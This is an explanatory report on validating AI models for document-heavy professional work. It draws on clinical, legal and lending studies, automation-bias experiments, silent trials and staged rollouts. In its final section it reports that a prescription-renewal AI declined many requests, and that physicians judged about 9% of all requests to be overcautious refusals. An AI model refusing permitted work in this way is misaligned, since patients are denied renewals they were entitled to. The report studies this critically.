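The Princeton safety measure multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. In the τ-bench tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were of low or medium severity.

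Even this measure can give very different systems the same score. Suppose that one system for summarising hospital records makes a low-severity error in 10% of summaries, such as misspelling a clinic's name. Another makes a high-severity error in 2.5% of them, such as leaving out a penicillin allergy. The expected severity is 0.025 for both (0.10 × 0.25 and 0.025 × 1), so both have a safety score of 0.975. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a concern in itself.

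Marking schemes can account for harm by deducting points for harmful errors. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 marking criteria. A criterion for essential content adds eight to ten points, and one for an error that makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical subtracts eight to ten.

Subtracting points doesn't fully solve the problem, because good content can offset the penalty for a dangerous mistake. On a legal question worth 40 points, for example, one answer might earn 36 but lose nine for giving the wrong deadline for filing a claim, leaving it with 27, or 68%. A shorter answer with no harmful advice might earn 24, or 60%. The first answer ranks higher, even though a client who followed it could lose the right to sue.

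Models with similar totals can also have different weaknesses. In Akyürek and colleagues' late-2025 results for law, GPT-5 scored well above Grok 4 Fast on procedural correctness but far below it on disclosing risks and ethical issues. Newer models have replaced both, but a firm choosing between their successors would still need to know whether a procedural mistake or a missing warning would harm its clients more.

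The amount of harm also depends on who sees the output before anyone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable working alone. A reviewer can catch a misspelled clinic name at a glance, but a missing allergy is much harder to notice because every sentence in the summary may be true.

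## What has happened when people used such systems in real work?

Studies of people using AI models have included patients, clinicians, law students and lawyers, and the results vary widely. Most used only written text. The exceptions are a trial with California debt-collection files, some of them scanned, and several studies of medical images. Nearly all the studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

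### Chatbots and members of the public

A randomised study of medical advice led by Oxford researchers found the widest gap between a model's score and its usefulness. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups were each given a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

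The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

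Much of the information went missing during the conversations. The models suggested a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. The first message was incomplete in 16, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from a model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

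The Oxford team then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They compared each model's accuracy on 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA, covering the same conditions, with how well people did when using it, and found the two largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Tests with AI models playing the patients didn't predict the results much better, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results varied less.

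The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone who has only read about one. All three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a benchmark question already contains the information needed to answer it, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can get that information from a worried person.

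### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians know which details matter, so they may benefit more from a model than the public does. Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In January 2025 Penda built a new version of a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. GPT-4o reads what the officer types and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, for example that an antibiotic seems unnecessary, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

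*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinical officers who had the AI tool with those who did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

However, the doctors judged the care from written records, which AI Consult prompts officers to make more complete. Errors in history-taking, which include missing details, fell the most, by 32%. Better notes could therefore account for part of the improvement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

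In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes in the same network. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

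After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another supplied 24 and 329, so the raw percentages partly compare clinics. The adjusted result is fairer but still uncertain, as it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

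Most patients with everyday illnesses recover regardless of what the clinic does, so this trial could have detected only a large benefit. According to Epocrates, a medical information service, detecting a modest one would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial did confirm that the officers' recorded decisions improved. Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The AI group also spent $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, and the model cost about $0.04 per patient.

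Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of these mistakes were presumably failures to act on it, which can harm patients just as following bad advice can.

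GPT-4o was also one of the three models in the Oxford study, where it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time on its own. That score would not have helped anyone predict the results when people used the model. Members of the public did worse with it than people using a search engine or their own knowledge, while Kenyan clinicians wrote better treatment plans with it.

### Legal research and drafting

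Specialist legal research tools search a collection of legal material before they answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep a model from inventing sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues tested several leading commercial products and found that they hallucinated, or produced false or unsupported content, in 17% to 33% of queries. The test appeared in a journal in 2025, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

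In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, citing real cases for principles the cases do not support. These errors are harder to spot than invented cases because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real case.

Another public defenders' office put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that 66% of the answers had a problem, even though the tool had relevant briefs. "Problem" here covers much more than hallucination, including answers that missed the nuances of the legal context. Experienced defenders wrote the queries, so the figure may describe their work fairly well, but we can infer little from it about simpler requests.

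Controlled trials have generally been more favourable. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. OpenAI had reported a year and a half earlier that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. That result was a poor guide to how much the model would improve students' legal analysis, and no one could have predicted from it that the main benefit would be speed.

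Later models also improved the work. Law Quadrangle (2025) describes a trial in which 127 law students completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They used Vincent AI (which searches legal sources), OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. o1-preview deepened the analysis but added hallucinations, so a buyer who looked only at the quality of the reasoning might have chosen the tool that hallucinated more.

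A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, with about 100 students and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the trial compared students who used AI from the start with students who used it only as a final editor, so the gain doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with not using it at all.

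### Reviewing real court files

The trial closest to professional document work used real court files. If the defendant in a debt lawsuit doesn't respond, the court can rule for the plaintiff, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check the paperwork first. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with judges and attorneys from the court to build an assistant for this task. Each case had about 55 pages of PDFs, some of them scanned. Separate software converted the pages to text, and GPT-4.1 picked out the passages relevant to each requirement. The assistant discarded any quotation it could not find in the original file. It then recommended whether to treat the requirement as satisfied and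 highlighted the supporting passage or table on the page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Average accuracy per requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and review time was 25.9% lower. The gains were largest when students had to search several pages for a fact. For example, accuracy on whether the evidence supported the claimed debt rose from 86% to 95%.

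The students reviewed 11 cases with a defect that should have stopped the case altogether, such as a claim filed too late. They rejected nine of these with the assistant and eight without it. With the assistant, they also wrongly rejected fewer valid cases. These numbers are small, but the assistant did not make reviewers careless about the worst defects. Students with the assistant did slightly worse at spotting faulty debtor addresses, catching 12 of 19, while those without it caught 13.

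The court had approved all 92 of the requests for default judgment that the researchers sampled, but they found six with defects serious enough to require rejection. The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, so the trial was easier than the real job in some ways. Court staff are more experienced but more rushed, and nobody yet knows how much the assistant would help them.

### Invented citations in court

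In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have since dealt with many similar filings, most of them from people representing themselves.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of these cases. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

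The total is still growing, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Delays in finding cases may also have contributed. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database had only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases later, so the counts for recent quarters may also grow.

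None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases worldwide are very few next to the roughly 15 million civil cases that US state courts alone receive each year, but many of those 15 million involved no AI, and judges do not catch every invented citation. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. The number could also rise while the technology improves, because more people use it. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

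Law firms could calculate their own error rates by recording how often they use AI and how often it is wrong, but many don't seem to keep even basic records. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

Individual cases show that invented authorities can make their way into the decisions of judges and arbitrators. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented authorities. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for a similar reason. Specialist products have also been implicated. Charlotin's database names CoCounsel, which Casetext once promoted with the GPT-4 bar exam study, as the tool used for an April 2026 filing that contained an invented case.

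### Finance

There is much less public evidence from finance. It is hard to find trials that measure how often staff make mistakes when AI helps them read company filings, loan applications or insurance claims. This lack of evidence doesn't mean the systems work badly. Courts publish their decisions, including embarrassing ones, while a bank that finds an error in its own loan files can usually correct it privately.

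More than 75% of UK financial services firms use AI, according to evidence in a January 2026 parliamentary report cited by Insurance Times. Some financial supervisors also use generative AI. BIS's *Starting with the basics*, a survey of their projects, reports that most of the systems already in use do basic document processing. Neither source gives an error rate.

Regulators' reviews have so far produced more evidence about how firms oversee AI than about how accurate it is. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, found that some firms let AI help write messages to clients without adequate review, according to PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations*. Some had no written procedures for when a person should check the output. Others did not consistently reassess the risks after a supplier updated its model. Such a firm would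 have trouble noticing that its tool had become less accurate, let alone measuring by how much.

Mortgage lenders were already using AI agents alongside loan officers before there was a public benchmark for this work, according to Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built the first one, *MortarBench*. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones. The test applications were synthetic and deliberately included many unusual cases, so real applications may be easier. The researchers also found that applicants' names affected the results, because models tended to treat non-English names as a sign that someone was foreign.

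The Los Angeles trial is probably the closest to field evidence on financial documents, because its files contain credit statements, account balances and payment dates. Its results are encouraging for narrow checks of such details, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would handle a 300-page annual report or a disputed insurance claim.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

Many of these systems depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes, and automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, makes that less likely. This bias is difficult to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Researchers can measure it by deliberately putting errors in the advice.

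*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was imaginary and its error rate high, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would make such mistakes with a real product. But they show that someone who reads images well alone may not do so after seeing a wrong answer.

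Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to consult a model. Some received advice containing errors, and others received error-free advice. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026).

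Citations let people check an AI system's answer, but a wrong answer can still mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 written questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

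More worryingly, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing sources. Those questions may have been harder, with textbooks that could support either answer. Still, the result matters for document work, where the usual advice is to choose a system that cites its sources. In Feng and colleagues' DocScope tests, models often gave the right answer with incomplete evidence. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers find it particularly hard to catch a wrong answer when the evidence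 looks good.

### How often do reviewers catch errors?

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read tissue images with AI advice. They made a worse diagnosis by following wrong advice in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so its wrong advice led to a worse diagnosis about 10% of the time. For a hospital with a less accurate model, the 10% figure is the better guide, though even that may be too low if its staff are less experienced or more tired.

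In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so consulting this model made their answers slightly less accurate overall. Experts under time pressure did not accept wrong advice more often, but their mistakes were larger.

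People may not notice whether AI has made their judgments more or less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* covers 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they seemed to know that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped.

Evidence from live care is scarcer and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%. That software was not a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more recent test of a chatbot that gathers information from patients before they see a specialist. The notes of doctors who received its summaries were indistinguishable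 from those of doctors who did not. The doctors evidently weren't copying the summaries, but the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake in one.

Another way to judge human review is to compare the results of the AI alone, people alone, and people using the AI. The table does this for four studies.

| Task | Material | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
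| Public naming a relevant condition | Text | 94.9% | Better than with AI | Under 34.5% |
| Doctors diagnosing cases | Text | About 90% | 74% | 76% |
| Dermatology questions | Text | 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Law students checking debt files | PDFs, some scanned | 93% | 88% | 94% |

The second row comes from a trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The scores in that row are those given in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors without GPT-4 could still use conventional references, as the control group in the Oxford study could. The last row shows averages over the seven legal requirements.

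In the three medical studies, people using the AI did worse than the AI by itself. The dermatology results show how this happened. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians kept their own correct answer 31 times when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 61 times when the AI was right.

Newer trials have not clearly changed this pattern. In one trial, *AI Consilium* (2026), two ways of combining doctors and AI both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working together still did not automatically beat the AI alone. People who know little about a subject, though, can do much better with AI than alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one.

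The comparison does not justify removing doctors from the process. Written test cases already include the findings that matter, which someone in a real clinic has to obtain by questioning and examining the patient. The comparison also counts every error equally, regardless of how much harm it could do.

Law students who reviewed debt files with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences are too small to be sure of, but Worledge and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the overall benefit, which is that AI helps most when people can check an answer faster than they could find it. A reviewer can confirm a payment date in seconds if the assistant highlights it on page 31, but checking for an omission still means reading the whole file.

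## What evidence should an organisation have before it relies on a model?

An organisation can start with tests on old files, which can't harm anyone, and move on to live work as the results allow. Medicine has the most developed version of this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages: development on past records, testing on data from other places and periods, a silent trial, an early study of how clinicians use the tool, a randomised trial, and surveillance afterwards. Lenders have less guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from US bank regulators, covers the validation and monitoring of models but leaves out generative AI.

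The table adapts the medical sequence to document work.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of the decision and tolerable errors | Whether people agree on what a failure is | How the system performs |
| Test on past documents | The error rate on the organisation's own kind of file | Whether live files will arrive in the same form |
| Stress tests | Which changes break the system | How often those changes happen |
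| Silent trial | Performance on live cases | How staff respond to the output |
| Test of staff and system together | Whether reviewers catch the system's errors | Whether they stay careful after months of routine |
| Controlled or staged rollout | The effect on real decisions | Rare failures, unless the rollout is very large |
| Monitoring | Whether performance has changed | Errors in cases that nobody rechecks |

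### Defining a failure

A lender might want a model to read signed loan agreements and list their covenants, which are promises the borrower makes. One covenant might require the borrower to keep its debt below 3.5 times its annual earnings. If the model leaves this covenant off the list, the lender may not notice when the borrower breaks it. The lender might decide that it can tolerate a missed covenant in at most 1 in 500 agreements.

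The lender has to state in writing that the limit applies to agreements, because a limit of 1 in 500 covenants would allow misses in almost 1 in 50 agreements if each had ten covenants. It also has to decide whether a covenant with the wrong ratio counts as missed, and whether the limit covers scanned and amended agreements. The lender needs a separate limit on false entries, because a system that lists every clause as a covenant will never miss one.

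### Testing on past agreements

The lender then runs the system on a random sample of past agreements. If the system misses a covenant in a share *p* of agreements, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* of them without a miss. The lender wants this chance to be no higher than 5% when *p* is 1 in 500, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,500.

If the system misses nothing in about 1,500 agreements, the lender can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1 in 500. To allow one miss, the lender needs a sample of about 2,370, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 for the sample size *n*, with *p* = 1/500.

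Public benchmarks are far too small for this. DocScope has 273 documents. Even if these were a random sample of the lender's files and a model got every one right, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1.1%, more than five times the lender's limit.

The lender has to decide how many agreements to test, and how many misses to allow, before it starts. Suppose it plans to test 1,500 agreements and allow no misses, but finds one and then tests another 870 to reach the larger sample, which allows one miss. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 500 can now pass with either no misses in the first 1,500 agreements or one miss in those and none in the next 870. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%.

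The test can also reject acceptable systems. A system that misses a covenant in 1 in 1,000 agreements, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 agreements without a miss. A lender that expects a few misses from an acceptable system should plan a larger test that allows for them.

Even 1,500 results without an error can provide much less independent evidence than the number suggests. If the agreements come from 40 standard templates, the system may do equally well or badly on every agreement from the same template. The failure rate may also be higher than average for some kinds of agreement. If 150 of the agreements have amendments and the system makes no mistakes on them, the lender can rule out only failure rates above about 2% for amended agreements.

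The lender also needs an accurate answer key. It already has lists of covenants that its staff made when they issued the loans, but staff miss things too. In the Los Angeles debt-collection study, researchers found six seriously defective files among 92 that the court had approved. The lender can save time by having a senior reviewer check only the agreements where the system and the old list differ. Someone should also reread a random sample of the agreements where they match, because a covenant that both the system and the staff missed won't show up as a difference.

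### Stress tests

Past agreements may include few of the problems that the system will meet, so the lender should create some for testing. It can reuse the robustness tests of Rabanser and colleagues, who reworded each task five ways and made the software tools fail with a probability of 20%.

The image swaps that Gu and colleagues used are also easy to adapt to contracts. The lender can copy an agreement, change the debt limit from 3.5 to 3.0 and test the system on both versions. A system that reports 3.5 each time isn't using the clause. The lender can also remove the page with the covenant, attach an amendment that cancels it, supply another borrower's agreement, or send no file at all. In the last two cases, the system should warn the user or decline to answer.

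Duke University's health system found two faults in Scout, its tool for answering questions about a patient's record, before they could do damage. Scout cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that part of the search software could fail partway through a task, after it had begun to return evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when that part had finished its turn, so it could in principle write an answer with no evidence behind it. The team moved the check to just before Scout writes its final answer, and now runs two tests for this problem before every release.

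Clinicians found the other fault while evaluating a model's drafts of discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the errors. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. A lender could likewise tell a model to copy financial ratios and not to calculate them.

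### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but decision-makers don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model was an image classifier, much older and simpler than today's multimodal models. It used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery.

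A model for identifying obstructed kidneys had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing gives 0.50. A separate research team ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020, while clinicians treated them as usual. The AUROC on these patients' 523 kidneys was 0.50. The model labelled every kidney as obstructed, so it missed no obstructions.

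The main cause of the low score was that the original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then retrained the model with the new cases added, and it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

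No test on the old images could have found this fault, because they all had the same format. Banks and law firms could easily have a similar problem if their archives hold clean PDFs but new documents arrive as phone photographs. The second trial also shows that one metric isn't enough, because the AUROC recovered fully but the model correctly cleared only about 54% of unobstructed kidneys, compared with 69% in the original test.

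Organisations can also use silent trials to check practical matters. Kwong and colleagues measured how long the tool took to use (under a minute) and checked that it caught at least 90% of obstructions for each sex and each make of ultrasound machine. *Artificial intelligence in context* adds data security and the choice of risk thresholds to these checks. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers stored a model's predictions of how long 1,052 heart patients would stay, and did not show the predictions to clinicians. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, they grouped the six months of results by month, which can reveal a gradual decline that a single average would hide.

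Many silent trials leave out the most useful check, which is to compare the model's output with what clinicians on site established about the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer made this comparison. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the Toronto study and the review, leads a project to write some and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

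A silent trial is usually too short to measure rare errors. If the lender signs 100 agreements a month and the system misses nothing for three months, the lender can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The trial would reveal a large breakdown like the one in Toronto, but the evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 500 has to come mainly from the bigger test on past agreements.

### Testing staff and system together

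*TRIAGE* distinguishes silent trials from studies in which people see the model's output, because only studies of the latter kind can measure changes in decisions or new problems such as automation bias. Studies of people using AI have often found results that the model's accuracy did not predict, so the lender also needs to test how its reviewers use the model.

Suppose the system misses a covenant in 2% of agreements and reviewers catch 90% of those misses. The final list will then lack a covenant for 0.2% of agreements, which is the limit of 1 in 500. A system whose miss rate is ten times the limit could therefore be acceptable if reviewers catch enough of its misses.

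The lender also needs evidence that its reviewers catch 90% of omissions. It can remove one covenant from the system's list for each of 100 agreements, mix these with ordinary agreements, and count how many covenants the reviewers restore. If they restore 90, the true rate could still be as low as about 84%, and roughly 1 in 300 agreements would then still be missing a covenant after review. Reviewers will probably be more careful than usual if they know about the test, so the lender should keep planting occasional errors after launch.

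In a randomised crossover trial, Duke had each clinician work both with and without Scout. Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%, and the results were more complete and at least about as accurate and relevant as those produced without it. The team also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no fabrications. By the same calculation as for the lender, this excludes only fabrication rates above about 1.6% of claims. A lower rate could still leave fabrications in some long summaries, because each contains many claims.

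### Rolling out in stages

After a successful trial, an organisation can give the system to more people or let it do more by itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance.

Duke requires more evidence as more people use a task, which is a saved set of instructions. A clinician can save a task for personal use but has to check the output every time. To share it with up to about five people, the team must test it on at least five patients and get success rates above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Sharing it with up to 20 people requires at least 30 test runs and a safety evaluation. By August 2026, staff had saved 752 tasks, and only two had approval for use across the health system.

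These numbers are very small by the lender's standards. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 30 out of 30 with one of almost 10%. The thresholds are a reasonable first filter while clinicians still check each answer, but meeting them would not justify removing that check. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them.

In January 2026 Utah began a riskier trial, letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state aims eventually to stop requiring a doctor's approval in advance, but in the first phase a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Doctronic had said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed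 with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the drop is a good reason to review every case at the start. Some of the drop came from disagreement between physicians. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the request was unnecessary. If a renewal counts as correct when either physician approved it, the figure is 97%. An organisation should decide in advance which figure to use, or it may be tempted to pick the higher one.

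Utah has published exact targets for Legion, another company. The state's Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. The first target allows at most four disagreements, which would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. The second allows at most nine, which would be compatible with a rate of about 1.6%. The second target therefore gives much stronger evidence, but only after the drugs have gone out.

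The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the whole approach, arguing that every refill needs a clinical reassessment because a patient might have side effects or be taking an outdated treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians review everything in the first phase, that any disagreement goes through further review and a risk assessment, and that the next phase can't begin until the system has been consistently safe.

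The reply deals with the immediate danger but only partly with the objection. Doctronic's physicians judge each renewal from the information the AI has collected. If both the AI and the physician missed a blood test the patient needed, the case would count as agreement. Following up with patients would be a better way to find such errors. The physicians also work for Doctronic, so it is welcome that Utah has added outside evaluators to its newer pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

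A randomised rollout, in which some staff or cases get the system and others don't, provides the most convincing evidence. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, kept its tool running silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it. Korom and colleagues could then see which warnings those clinicians would have received and compare similar cases in the two groups. But only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised by December 2025 were linked to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

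### Sending uncertain cases to people

The system can abstain on some cases, or attach a confidence score to each answer so that the lender can send answers below a threshold to a person. Scoring works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Rabanser and colleagues' results were mixed on this, so a lender should test whether it holds for its own agreements.

To do this, the lender chooses a threshold using one set of agreements and checks it on another. If it used the same set for both, it could pick a threshold that happened to exclude the mistakes in that set. The limit of 1 in 500 now applies only to the agreements that the system handles alone. If the threshold sends 20% of agreements to people, the lender needs about 1,870 in the second set to leave 1,500 that the system handles alone.

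Errors in the answer key can also distort measures of a model's confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence scores looked much better after they removed questions with faulty answers, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as overconfidence when the key is wrong.

The lender should also look at the cases that went to people. In Utah, Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more of them. That could also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned, so the company would need to measure both kinds of error again.

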